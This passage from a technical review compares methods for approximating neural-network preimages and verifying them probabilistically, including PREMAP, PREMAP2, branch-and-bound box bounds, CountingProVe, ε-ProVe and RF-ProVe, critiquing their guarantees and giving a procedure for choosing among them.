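The difference matters most when the estimate is 100%. In one test on the digit classifier, with r = 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to produce two polytopes that covered every sampled image. This does not prove that the classifier is robust, because the samples could have missed a small uncovered region.

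The same issue affects PREMAP's algorithm for quantitative claims of the form "at least a share p of these inputs produces an output in O". Zhang and colleagues describe the algorithm as sound, and as complete when it splits neurons. It refines an inner bound and returns "true" once the bound's volume reaches p times the volume of the input set. The published pseudocode uses an estimate of the bound's volume, but the soundness proof assumes that this volume is exact.

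The first version of the algorithm avoided this mismatch by using the estimate only as a quick first check and computing the exact volume before returning "true". The proof then holds, but computing the exact volume is #P-hard when the number of inputs can grow. It is probably manageable for the three tested controllers, which have between three and eight varying inputs, but not for images.

With p = 90%, the algorithm confirmed claims about VCAS in 5.6 seconds, cart-pole in 12.1 seconds and the lunar lander in 429 seconds. The estimated shares were 90.8%, 90.0% and 90.0%, respectively. With 10,000 uniform samples from the whole domain, the standard error of an estimate would be 0.3 percentage points, so a true share of 89.8% could easily pass the 90% test. Testing after every round makes passing by chance more likely.

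Completeness has a similar problem. The algorithm returns "false" only after it has split every unstable neuron, when the inner bound equals the preimage. This can take exponentially many regions, and the final comparison still needs an exact volume. In the two-neuron example, exactly 31.25% of the square is unsafe, so the claim that at least 31.25% is unsafe is true. But a sampled estimate would fall below that threshold about half the time, even if the preimage were known exactly.

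An outer bound could refute some claims much sooner. In the example, the outer bound has area 2/3 after one split on h1, which disproves the claim that at least 70% of the square is unsafe.

### Exact probabilities from boxes

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, avoid measuring polytopes altogether. Their method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a condition on the output holds, starting from 0 and 1:

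1. Take the undecided boxes with the largest probability.
2. Bound the output on each box by linear relaxation.
3. If the condition holds throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it fails throughout, subtract the probability from the upper bound.
4. Cut the boxes that are still undecided in two, and return to step 1.

If inputs are uniform, the probability of a box is its volume divided by the domain's volume, which takes a few multiplications to compute. Box probabilities have exact formulas for many other distributions, including mixtures and Bayesian networks (models that build a joint distribution from simple dependencies between variables). Correlated normal inputs work too, because an extra linear layer can produce them from independent ones. The bounds have no sampling error, but the method does not account for rounding errors.

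In the two-neuron example, if the square is cut into four vertical strips of width 1/4, linear relaxation proves that the right-hand strip is entirely unsafe and the left-hand strip entirely safe, so the violation rate lies between 25% and 75%. With 16 small squares, the upper bound falls to 62.5%. The bounds approach the true rate of 31.25% slowly because, as in exact bisection, boxes near the slanted edges stay undecided. PREMAP's polytopes can follow those edges, but then their volumes are harder to compute.

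Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability if the boundary has probability zero and the method keeps returning to every box and every input. The rule that worked best for choosing which input to cut does not meet the second condition. A variant that cuts the longest side at regular intervals meets it and performs about as well. To settle a claim in finite time, the true value must also differ from the threshold.

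On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, the method took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on more powerful hardware. On eight new income-prediction problems with one to eight inputs, the method solved seven within an hour.

### PREMAP2

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (latest version April 2026) keeps PREMAP's loop but changes how it splits neurons, draws samples and updates bounds.

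The original rule divides the samples evenly, without considering how much a split will tighten the bounds. PREMAP2 instead scores each neuron mainly by its relaxation error and how strongly that error affects the output bound. In tests with random combinations of scoring rules, giving the original rule more weight was associated with slower progress.

PREMAP draws one fixed set of sample points at the start, and every split divides it. After ten even splits, a region has about a thousandth of the original points, too few to choose slopes or estimate volumes. PREMAP2 draws new points when a region has too few. If random draws from the input domain rarely hit the region, it uses a random walk inside a polytope that encloses the region, and discards points where a split neuron is in the wrong state.

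Reverse propagation carries the effect of a split back to earlier layers. It works like relaxed clipping. If a split requires z < 0, then any linear lower bound on z must also be negative, which can narrow the ranges of earlier neurons as well as inputs. In experiments that switched the improvements off one by one, the new scoring rules helped most, while reverse propagation and the related updates of hidden-layer limits helped little because they took time to run.

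Skipping unpromising regions also helped. When computing an inner bound, PREMAP2 can drop a region where no sample belongs to the preimage, since this can only make the bound smaller. It also fixes a neuron to one side of its switching boundary if all the samples fall on that side. For an outer bound, this is safe only if the method also keeps the other side, which may contain preimage points that no sample hit.

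The next table shows inner bounds for the three controllers. The target was 75%, and the neuron-splitting runs had a ten-minute limit. The input-splitting results come from Zhang and colleagues' own experiments on the same tasks, so the hardware may differ.

| Controller | PREMAP, input splits | PREMAP, neuron splits | PREMAP2, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 75.5% in 31 s | 26.6% in 600 s | 77.6% in 21 s |
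| Lunar lander | 75.1% in 48 s | 48.8% in 600 s | 75.0% in 30 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 75.1% in 183 s | 0% in 600 s | 46.5% in 596 s |

PREMAP2 is far better than PREMAP when both split neurons. It is only modestly better than PREMAP with input splitting on the first two tasks, and worse on Dubins rejoin. PREMAP2 computed outer bounds faster than PREMAP on all three controllers, cutting the time on Dubins rejoin from 221 seconds to 2.

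PREMAP2 can also use the bootstrap to compute confidence intervals for its volume estimates, by repeatedly resampling from its own samples and recalculating. With 2,000 samples, 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most tasks. These intervals can be too narrow, however. If all 2,000 samples in a region lie inside the bound, every recalculation gives 100% and the interval has zero width, but 2,000 samples would all miss an uncovered share of 0.1% about one time in seven.

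An estimate based on sampling can be wrong even when the preimage is exact, as a fairness test shows. The test measured how often small networks predict a high income for women and for men, given a realistic distribution of inputs. For a network with two hidden neurons, the method of Boetius and colleagues gave bounds of 56.4% to 57.4% for women and 67.8% to 68.8% for men. PREMAP2 split both neurons and so had the exact preimage, but its estimates of 58.4% for women and 69.5% for men were outside those bounds. The distribution gives most of its weight to a small part of the domain, so few of the uniform samples contribute much to the estimate.

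On a larger network with 15 hidden neurons, the box method timed out after ten minutes, while PREMAP2 finished in about half a minute. Its bounds put the difference between men and women at 13.7 to 17.4 percentage points. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* concludes that the network exceeds the allowed difference of 15 points, but these bounds don't establish that, because they include values below 15.

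### Patch attacks on convolutional networks

In a patch attack, someone changes one small area of an image, for example by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. PREMAP2's main test uses 32 × 32 pixel colour images of traffic signs. Every pixel in a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels can take any colour, which gives 27 to 108 varying inputs. The preimage is the set of patch patterns that leave the classification unchanged.

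One of the two networks is fully connected, with three layers of 300 neurons. The other is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters across the whole image. It has fewer parameters but far more neurons, with 28,800 ReLUs in its first layer alone. The table gives the share of cases in which each method reached 90% estimated coverage within ten minutes. The hard cases are those that needed at least one split.

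| Method | Fully connected, all cases | Fully connected, hard | Convolutional, all cases | Convolutional, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP (neuron splits) | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |
| PREMAP2 (neuron splits) | 85% | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| Boetius and colleagues (input splits) | 29% | 4% | 13% | 5% |

The low figures for input splitting are expected from the argument about high dimensions. The original PREMAP could not handle convolutional networks, so it needed some of PREMAP2's code for this comparison.

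Patches near the centre of a traffic sign were harder than patches near the edge of the image. PREMAP2 can also handle patches that aren't rectangular. In one test, it certified a stop sign against a triangular patch of added brightness, modelled on a sunbeam.

A 90% inner bound shows that the network keeps its classification on a large, explicitly described set of patterns, but it does not certify that a patch attack will fail. Most of the volume consists of patterns that look like random noise, which rarely change the classification. An attacker needs to find only one pattern outside the bound that does.

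## Estimating a preimage from samples

A method can estimate a preimage just by running the network on random inputs, instead of proving containment with linear bounds as PREMAP does. This works for any architecture and activation function, and each run takes very little time, but the results hold only with a certain probability.

Marzari and colleagues have developed three algorithms of this kind. CountingProVe (2023) estimates the violation rate, while ε-ProVe (2024) and RF-ProVe (2026) return boxes that approximate the preimage. Each has theorems about its accuracy. Some of these theorems are sound and useful, but others guarantee almost nothing for networks with more than a few inputs, and one has an error in its proof.

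### CountingProVe

The exact counter that bisects the domain is too slow for a large domain, but it can handle a small one. CountingProVe therefore counts violations in one small part of the domain and scales up the result. It adapts a 2007 method by Gomes and colleagues for counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. One repetition works as follows:

1. Sample inputs from the current region and find the median of the violating ones along one coordinate.
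2. Cut the region at the median, so that each side contains about half of the violations.
3. Toss a coin to choose a side, and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining region (the leaf) exactly.
5. Multiply the leaf's violation rate by the leaf's share of the domain, then by 2^s, and finally by 2^(−β), where β is a small positive number.

After t repetitions, the smallest of the t estimates is the lower bound on the violation rate.

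In the two-neuron example, half of the unsafe area lies to the right of x1 = 27/32. If the first cut is there and the coin flip leads to the right side, the leaf fills 5/32 of the square and is entirely unsafe. Doubling 5/32 gives 5/16, the true rate. The left side fills 27/32 of the square, and 5/27 of it is unsafe, so it also gives 5/16. A bad cut at x1 = 1/2 would give 0 on the left and 5/8 on the right, which are both wrong but still average 5/16.

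This is true of any sequence of cuts. Each coin toss keeps a violating input with probability 1/2, whichever side of the cut it is on, so the input ends up in the leaf with probability 2^(−s). Multiplying by 2^s corrects for this on average, so the expected estimate is exactly the true rate p before the final factor and 2^(−β)·p after it.

Markov's inequality turns this average into a guarantee. A nonnegative random number is at least c times its mean with probability at most 1/c, so a single estimate exceeds p with probability at most 2^(−β). For β = 0.02 this is 98.6%, which is almost no guarantee at all. But the smallest of t independent estimates exceeds p only if all of them do, so

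P(lower bound > p) ≤ 2^(−βt).

With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the right-hand side is 2^(−7), or 0.8%. The lower bound is therefore correct with 99.2% confidence, even if the cuts are bad.

CountingProVe gets an upper bound by estimating the share of safe inputs in the same way and subtracting the result from 1. This bound also has 99.2% confidence. Marzari and colleagues state the same confidence for the interval between the two bounds, but either bound can fail, so the proof supports only 98.4% confidence that both hold. Increasing t from 350 to 383 would raise this to 99%.

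CountingProVe produced intervals for 34 networks on property 2 of ACAS Xu, with an average width of 2.83 percentage points and an average time of 242 minutes. The lower bound was above zero for 32 of them. It was highest for network 2_7, whose interval ran from 2.35% to 5.22%. On the two-input network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, CountingProVe returned an interval from 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes, about a sixth of the exact counter's time.

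### CountingProVe against plain sampling

CountingProVe should be compared with sampling rather than with the exact counter, because its answer is also statistical. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 9,200 uniform samples give a 99% confidence interval 3.4 percentage points wide. Running a small network that many times takes a fraction of a second.

The next table shows CountingProVe's results on the same two-input network for three choices of β and t, with at least 99% confidence in each bound. If every cut divided both the violations and the safe inputs exactly in half, the lower bound would be 2^(−β)·p and the upper bound would be 1 − 2^(−β)·(1 − p). The interval would then be 1 − 2^(−β) wide for any network.

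| β | t | Interval | Width | Width with perfect cuts | Time | Plain samples for the same width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.4 points | 1.4 points | 34 min | about 9,200 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 7.8 points | 6.7 points | 8 min | about 1,700 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 65.0 points | 64.6 points | 32 s | 26 |

Most of the width in the last two rows comes from β. A smaller β requires more repetitions for the same confidence, which makes the smallest estimate more likely to come from an unlucky series of cuts.

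Good cuts require many samples. Marzari and colleagues used 1.5 million samples to place a cut in this test. The interval was 13.8 points wide with 500,000 samples and 2.2 with 5 million. But one set of 1.5 million samples, used directly to estimate the violation rate, would give an interval only 0.27 points wide. CountingProVe uses these samples to find medians and discards the more precise information they contain about the rate.

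The exact count contributes little, because a program could run the network on every grid point in a leaf. With steps of 0.001, the two-input domain has about a million grid points. Each point remains after 17 cuts with probability 1/131,072, so a leaf contains about eight points on average.

A more elaborate method could help most when the violation rate p is small, because plain sampling then needs on the order of 1/p samples to find a violation. With perfect cuts and β = 0.02, CountingProVe's lower bound would be within 1.4% of the true rate, however small that rate was. But the algorithm uses sampled violations to place its cuts, and it cuts at random if it finds none. Some of the 350 leaves will then almost certainly contain no violations, and the lower bound will be zero.

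The upper bound is no better for rare violations, since it cannot fall below 1.4% even with perfect cuts and no violations. For network 3_3, which satisfies property 2, CountingProVe took 245 minutes to return an interval from 0% to 2.54%. Fewer than 200 samples, none of them violations, would give the same upper bound.

CountingProVe took 246 minutes to produce an interval of 0.45% to 5.01% for the violation rate of network 2_1. When Marzari and colleagues later tested ε-ProVe, they also drew a million uniform samples for the same network and property. The sampling took 0.6 seconds on newer hardware and gave a violation rate of 0.75%, with a 99% interval from about 0.59% to 0.91%. CountingProVe therefore seems to have no advantage over plain sampling for estimating a violation rate under uniform inputs.

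The research group's public code does not yet include CountingProVe. lmarza, in *ProbVerNet*, provides ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe and lists CountingProVe as coming soon.

### How many clean samples certify a box

ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe both rely on a result about tolerance limits that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942.

If we draw n inputs uniformly from a box, then with probability at least 1 − R^n, at least a fraction R of the box has outputs no smaller than the smallest sampled output. If that smallest output satisfies the property, so does at least a fraction R of the box.

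Setting R^n ≤ δ gives the same number of clean samples as the earlier test for rare violations:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(R).

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379. All the samples must pass and be independent of the choice of box.

The test reliably detects large errors but often misses small ones. A box that is 1% wrong has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. A box that is 0.1% wrong passes a quarter of the time, and one that is 0.05% wrong passes half the time.

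### ε-ProVe

ε-ProVe uses this test inside a tree of boxes. To find the safe part of a domain, it starts with the whole domain and repeats four steps:

1. Take an unclassified box, run the network on n random inputs from it, and record the smallest and largest outputs. A safe output is zero or more.
2. If the smallest output is at least zero, classify the box as safe.
3. If the largest output is below zero, classify the box as unsafe.
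4. Otherwise cut the box in two and return both halves to the list, unless the box has already reached the minimum size ε.

ε-ProVe leaves out boxes that are still mixed at the minimum size, so the safe set it returns tends to be too small. It can also classify a box wrongly, because the sampled range of outputs can be narrower than the true one.

The algorithm tests many boxes, and each test can go wrong. Marzari and colleagues account for this by making each test stricter. For an overall confidence α across m boxes, they require

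n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln(R).

With α = 99.9% and R = 0.995, the number of samples needed per box, n, rises from 1,379 for one box to 3,216 for 10,000 boxes. The experiments used 3,500 samples per box. If the theorem's conditions hold, then with probability at least 99.9%, at most 0.5% of each returned box is unsafe.

The correction has a small gap. In the theorem, m is the number of boxes that the algorithm returns, but it should be the number of boxes tested, because every test of a partly unsafe box is a chance for a false pass, including tests of boxes that the algorithm then cuts. This is easy to fix because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of m. Half a million tests would need about 4,000 samples each.

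The same theorem promises coverage. If the safe set consists of boxes whose sides are all at least kε, for some k of at least 3, ε-ProVe covers at least

((k − 2)/k)^d

of it, where d is the number of inputs. For this to hold, 1 − R must be smaller than ε^d, the volume of the smallest box when the domain has volume 1. Otherwise, a small safe box could lie inside a large unsafe one without any sample hitting it, and ε-ProVe would classify the large box as unsafe.

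ACAS Xu cannot meet this condition with R = 0.995. Since kε cannot exceed 1 and k is at least 3, ε is at most 1/3. With five inputs, ε^5 is then at most 0.41%, which is less than 1 − R = 0.5%. Choosing ε = 0.1 would require at least 690,000 samples per box. The good coverage in the next table is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

The reference values come from the exact counter for the two random networks and from a million uniform samples for the others. The navigation networks steer a robot that has no map.

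| Network | Inputs | Boxes | Share returned as safe | Reference safe share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, first | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Random, second | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s |
| Navigation, first | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| Navigation, second | 22 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu 2_1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu 3_3 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |

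For the two networks with a single box, a formal verifier confirmed that the whole domain was safe. On a third random network, an exact counter checked all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe returned. Only two contained violations, which covered 0.031% and 0.049% of their respective boxes, well below the permitted 0.5%.

How tight these results are depends on whether the goal is to approximate the safe inputs or the unsafe ones. For ACAS Xu 2_1, ε-ProVe covers about 98% of the safe inputs. It leaves 2.53% of the domain uncertified, while only 0.75% is unsafe. If a shield used the uncertified part as an outer bound on the unsafe inputs, about 70% of the inputs within that bound would be safe.

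Sampled ranges can also help a formal method. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) use sampled ranges for hidden neurons to tighten a linear relaxation. The final bounds are therefore statistical, with a confidence of at least 99% in their tests.

### RF-ProVe

A single tree can cut a preimage into thousands of small boxes, which are hard to interpret and can exhaust a computer's memory. RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues published in March 2026, looks for fewer and larger boxes by growing many shallow trees. It resembles a random forest, a standard machine learning method in which many decision trees vote on a classification, but its trees don't vote. RF-ProVe collects boxes from all of them:

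1. Draw 20,000 inputs uniformly from the domain and label each one by whether the network maps it into the output set.
2. Train a set of decision trees on random resamples of this data. Each tree repeatedly cuts the domain at a threshold on one input, choosing cuts that separate the two labels well, and stops after at most five levels.
3. From the next tree, take every leaf that contains only inputs labelled as belonging to the preimage. Each such leaf is a box.
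4. Draw n fresh inputs from the box and keep it only if all of them belong to the preimage. Skip this test if the box already contains n training inputs.
5. Remove boxes that lie entirely inside others, and estimate the coverage from new samples. Stop if it has reached the target. Otherwise, return to step 3.

Marzari and colleagues set R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which gives n = 1,379. To measure what the fresh samples contribute, they also ran the algorithm without step 4, so that it kept every leaf that looked pure.

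| Controller | Fresh samples | Boxes | Coverage | Error rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | no | 190 | 76.33% | 3.54% | 20 s |
| Lunar lander | yes | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | no | 308 | 90.26% | 3.43% | 39 s |
| Dubins rejoin | yes | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Testing on fresh samples reduced the error rate by a factor of more than 11. A leaf with only a few training inputs can easily look pure by chance, and the training algorithm selects cuts that make leaves look pure. The test also cut the number of boxes by more than half at almost the same coverage, probably because it removed many small boxes near the boundary.

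### RF-ProVe's coverage theorem

RF-ProVe has a coverage theorem much like ε-ProVe's. It divides the domain into grid cells with sides of length ξ and assumes that the preimage is a union of boxes with sides of at least kξ, where k is again at least 3. With N inputs, the theorem guarantees coverage of at least ((k − 2)/k)^N.

The proof asks that each cell inside the preimage receive at least n training inputs. A cell has volume ξ^N, so the training sample must contain more than

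n / ξ^N

inputs. Marzari and colleagues set ξ = 2^(−D) for trees of depth D, which gives 1/32 for the depth of five they used. The next table shows what the theorem then requires and promises. The third column assumes that the preimage consists of boxes with sides of at least 1/4 of the domain's width. The last column assumes that it fills the whole domain.

| Inputs | Training sample must exceed | Promised coverage, sides of 1/4 | Promised coverage, whole domain |
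|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44,128 | 75% | 94% |
| 2 | 1.4 million | 56% | 88% |
| 4 | 1.4 billion | 32% | 77% |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 10% | 60% |

The 20,000 training inputs in the experiments are too few even for a network with one input. With four inputs, there is on average one training input for every 52 cells.

More samples would not be enough, because the guaranteed coverage also shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The lunar lander and Dubins rejoin controllers each have eight. With ξ = 1/32, the theorem cannot guarantee the target coverage of 75% or 90% for either controller, even if the preimage were the whole domain. Guaranteeing 90% in that easiest case would require cells with sides of 1/153 and more than 10^20 training samples.

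The proof also makes three assumptions that do not fit the algorithm or typical networks:

- It assumes that every leaf is pure. Trees with a depth limit often end in mixed leaves, which RF-ProVe discards. In the two-neuron example, a tree with a single cut can at best find the strip x1 ≥ 3/4. The two prongs stay in a mixed leaf no matter how many samples there are.
- It multiplies the trees' probabilities of missing a cell, as if each tree had its own independent sample. The algorithm draws one sample and reuses it for every tree, so if no training input falls in a cell, every tree misses it.
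- It assumes that the preimage is a finite union of boxes, which is false for any preimage with a slanted edge.

RF-ProVe's coverage figures come from step 5, which counts the new samples from the preimage that fall inside the boxes. This estimate is valid without the theorem and needs only a moderate number of samples when the preimage fills a reasonable share of the domain. However, a separate part of the preimage that fills 0.005% of the domain has a 37% chance of containing none of the 20,000 training inputs.

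Marzari and colleagues also tested RF-ProVe on synthetic problems with 2 to 30 inputs, using a fixed training sample of 20,000 and allowing an error of 5%. The number of boxes grew only slowly, and coverage stayed above 75%. For 30 inputs, the theorem with ξ = 1/32 would guarantee at most 14% coverage.

But such results cannot extend to every network. Five levels of cuts can restrict at most five inputs, so each box leaves at least 25 of the 30 inputs unrestricted. RF-ProVe can succeed only if a few inputs at a time are enough to determine that the output is in the target set.

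A single linear unit can violate this condition. Suppose that 30 inputs each lie between 0 and 1, and the preimage is the half of the domain where their sum is at least 15. The purest box that five cuts can produce restricts five inputs to values close to 1. The other 25 must then add up to at least about 10, which fails for about 4% of random inputs, so at least about 4% of any such box lies outside the preimage. With R = 0.995, RF-ProVe would almost certainly return nothing. Linear relaxation would return the exact preimage as one polytope, because the unit has no ReLU to relax.

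### From pure boxes to a pure union

The purity test has a sounder basis than the coverage theorem, but it applies to one box at a time. For three reasons, it does not support Marzari and colleagues' conclusion that at most a share 1 − R of the whole returned set lies outside the preimage.

First, RF-ProVe doesn't correct for the number of tests. The value δ = 0.001 is the probability that a given bad box passes, so the probability that at least one passes can be much higher. Its largest example has 2,000 trees of depth five, which could produce up to 32,000 candidate boxes. If all of them were just over 0.5% wrong, about 32 would pass. Dividing δ by the number of candidates fixes this and raises n from 1,379 to 3,448. The ε-ProVe theorem includes a similar correction, but the RF-ProVe theorem does not.

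Second, RF-ProVe does not test large boxes on fresh samples. A leaf that fills about 7% of the domain will typically contain 1,379 training inputs, so RF-ProVe accepts it without drawing more samples. But these inputs are not independent of the box, because the tree used them to place its cuts. If a wrong input had fallen just inside the leaf, the tree would probably have moved the cut to exclude it. The resulting bias may be small for large leaves, but the formula for n does not account for it. Testing every box on fresh samples would remove the bias but require 1,379 network runs per box.

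The third problem is that boxes from different trees can overlap, and RF-ProVe removes a box only if another contains it completely. The proof treats the sum of the boxes' volumes as the volume of their union, which is correct only if the boxes are disjoint. If they overlap, the shared part counts once in the union, while errors in separate places still add up.

This can happen with boxes along a curved boundary. Suppose a domain has two inputs, and 200 candidate boxes have the same area and the same lower left corner. Each box is 2.3% wider and 2.2% shorter than the one before, so their upper right corners form a staircase along the boundary. Only the tip of each upper right corner lies outside the preimage. These tips do not overlap, and each makes up 0.05% of its box.

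Each box passes the fresh test about half the time, so RF-ProVe would keep about 100 of them. These boxes overlap so much that their union has only about 5.3 times the area of one box, but it contains all 100 tips. The union's error rate is therefore about 0.9%, which exceeds the promised limit of 0.5% even though each box's own error rate is a tenth of that limit.

If every box has an error rate of at most 1 − R, what does follow is

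error rate of the union ≤ (1 − R) × (sum of the boxes' volumes) / (volume of the union).

The last fraction is the average number of boxes that cover a point of the union. It is 1 for disjoint boxes such as ε-ProVe's, so the limit for each box also holds for the whole set. For 136 boxes that overlap almost completely, the bound would be close to 68%.

RF-ProVe's measured error rates in the table above are 0.3%, so overlap did not push them over the limit in these tests. Still, a single box with an error rate of 0.3% would pass a fresh test less than 2% of the time. Overlap, the exemption for large boxes or a large number of candidates could each explain why the union has a higher error rate than a typical box that passes.

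Sampling directly from the union would avoid all three problems. A program can draw points from the overlapping boxes, as Bringmann and Friedrich do for overlapping convex pieces, and keep each point with probability 1/c, where c is the number of boxes that contain it. The points it keeps are uniform over the union. If 1,379 such points, drawn after the boxes are final, all belong to the preimage, the error rate of the whole set is at most 0.5% with 99.9% confidence, however much the boxes overlap.

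## Choosing a method and checking its output

In their tests of RF-ProVe, Marzari and colleagues ran exact, linear relaxation and sampling methods on the same problem. Their results are a useful starting point for choosing a method, but they don't settle some important comparisons.

### One comparison of all three families

The test used the VCAS collision avoidance networks and the controllers for cart-pole, lunar lander and Dubins rejoin. The target coverage was 90% for VCAS and Dubins rejoin, and 75% for cart-pole and lunar lander. The two sampling methods, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, had an error limit of 0.5%. Exact results are given only for VCAS because the exact method cannot handle the larger controllers.

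| Task | Method | Polytopes | Coverage | Error rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| Cart-pole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cart-pole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
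| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, the exact method took almost two hours, while every approximate method took less than 13 seconds. RF-ProVe's best result was on Dubins rejoin, where it was the only method to reach the target. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems there after producing thousands of boxes.

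RF-ProVe's advantage is smaller on the other tasks. Marzari and colleagues write that RF-ProVe needed less computation time across all tasks, but ε-ProVe was faster on cart-pole and lunar lander, while returning three to ten times as many boxes. On lunar lander, PREMAP took only 26 seconds longer than RF-ProVe, and PREMAP's result contains no wrong inputs.

The research group that ran the test also developed two of the four methods. PREMAP produced 1,002 polytopes on Dubins rejoin, so it seems to have stopped at its usual limit of 1,000 rounds. In their own test on the same input domain, Zhang and colleagues set a target of 75%, which PREMAP reached with 677 polytopes. The next 325 polytopes added less than four percentage points, so at that pace PREMAP would have needed about a thousand more to reach 90%.

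The exact method's running time is also weak evidence of how fast exact computation can be in general, because walking from region to region would probably be much faster on these networks.

Each coverage figure is an estimate from 10,000 samples, so small differences are not meaningful. If half of those samples fall in the preimage, the standard error at 90% coverage is about 0.4 percentage points. The three approximate results on VCAS are therefore indistinguishable. All the tasks have at most eight inputs, and none involves images.

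The test also used PREMAP instead of its successor, PREMAP2. There seems to be no published experiment that compares PREMAP2 directly with RF-ProVe, but both have been tested separately on some of the same tasks. On VCAS, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* reports that PREMAP2 reached 96.4% coverage with seven regions in 0.8 seconds. PREMAP2 took half a second longer than RF-ProVe, but it achieved higher coverage and proved that every returned input is correct. On cart-pole, with the same input domain, PREMAP2 took 21 seconds and RF-ProVe took 4.5.

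On Dubins rejoin, where neuron splitting works badly, PREMAP2 reached only 46.5%, compared with 90.1% for RF-ProVe, even though PREMAP2 was tested with one input limited to a third of the range used for RF-ProVe. The hardware also differed, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that RF-ProVe still has a large advantage on Dubins rejoin and hardly any on VCAS.

The later comparison by Hess and Feuerriegel includes PREMAP2 but not RF-ProVe. Doubling PREMAP2's refinement budget from 1,024 to 2,048 increased its time from 117 to 228 seconds but left its coverage at 80%, so extra computing time may add very little coverage, even with only two inputs.

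### A decision procedure

It makes sense to begin with the questions that take the least work to answer, because they may make the others unnecessary.

1. Does any violation exist? Run a decision verifier. If it proves that there are none, no other method is needed. Otherwise, go on to the next question. In one cart-pole test by Zhang and colleagues, α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to report that a property failed. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes covering 94.9% of the inputs for which the property held.
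2. Is a rate enough? If so, sample. About 38,000 runs of the network give the violation rate to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. If the rate needs proven bounds, the box method of Boetius and colleagues is an option for networks with up to about eight inputs.
3. Must every returned input be correct? If so, use an exact method or linear relaxation. The table below gives a choice for each size of problem.
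4. Are a few wrong inputs acceptable? If so, RF-ProVe gives the shortest list of boxes. ε-ProVe is often faster, and its boxes do not overlap, so their volumes can simply be added. The size of the network matters little for either method, but RF-ProVe may return nothing if the output depends on many inputs at once.
5. Will a person read the result? If so, boxes are easier to interpret than general polytopes. On Dubins rejoin, a PREMAP polytope can have six slanted faces, one for each condition on the outputs, and each face can involve all eight inputs. An RF-ProVe box is just a list of limits on up to five inputs.

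| Inputs that vary | Network | Method | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to about 5 | a few dozen neurons | region walk | the exact preimage |
| up to about 8 | two layers of 64 to 256 neurons | PREMAP with input splits | 75% coverage in seconds to ten minutes |
| about 25 to 100 | small image classifiers | PREMAP2 with neuron splits | 90% coverage within ten minutes in most cases |
| several hundred, each with a narrow range | about 600 neurons | PREMAP with neuron splits | 75% coverage in minutes if the ranges are narrow enough |
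| more than this | larger networks | decision verifier and sampling | often a yes/no answer, and an estimated rate, but no regions |

These limits are approximate and come from published tests, and some problems don't fit them. On VCAS, for example, PREMAP2 does very well despite the small number of inputs. Outer bounds usually need fewer polytopes than inner bounds, so a shield that only has to enclose the unsafe inputs may work on a larger problem than the table suggests.

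### Checking coverage and containment

PREMAP or RF-ProVe can stop early because a coverage estimate is too high by chance, which makes the final estimate slightly too high on average. Estimating coverage again from new samples after the method has finished removes this bias.

By Hoeffding's inequality, 26,492 samples from the preimage are enough to measure coverage to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. If the preimage fills a tenth of the domain, collecting them takes about 265,000 runs of the network. The result fails the check if the new estimate is more than one percentage point below the target.

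The preimage samples that fall outside the returned set show what is missing. If they form a thin layer along the boundary, the pieces are too coarse. If they form a separate cluster, the method has probably missed a whole part of the preimage.

A decision verifier can prove that a box lies entirely inside the preimage, which sampling cannot do. For each box, the verifier checks whether any input in it produces an output outside the target set. If the result is UNSAT for every box, their union is a proven inner bound, even if a sampling method found the boxes.

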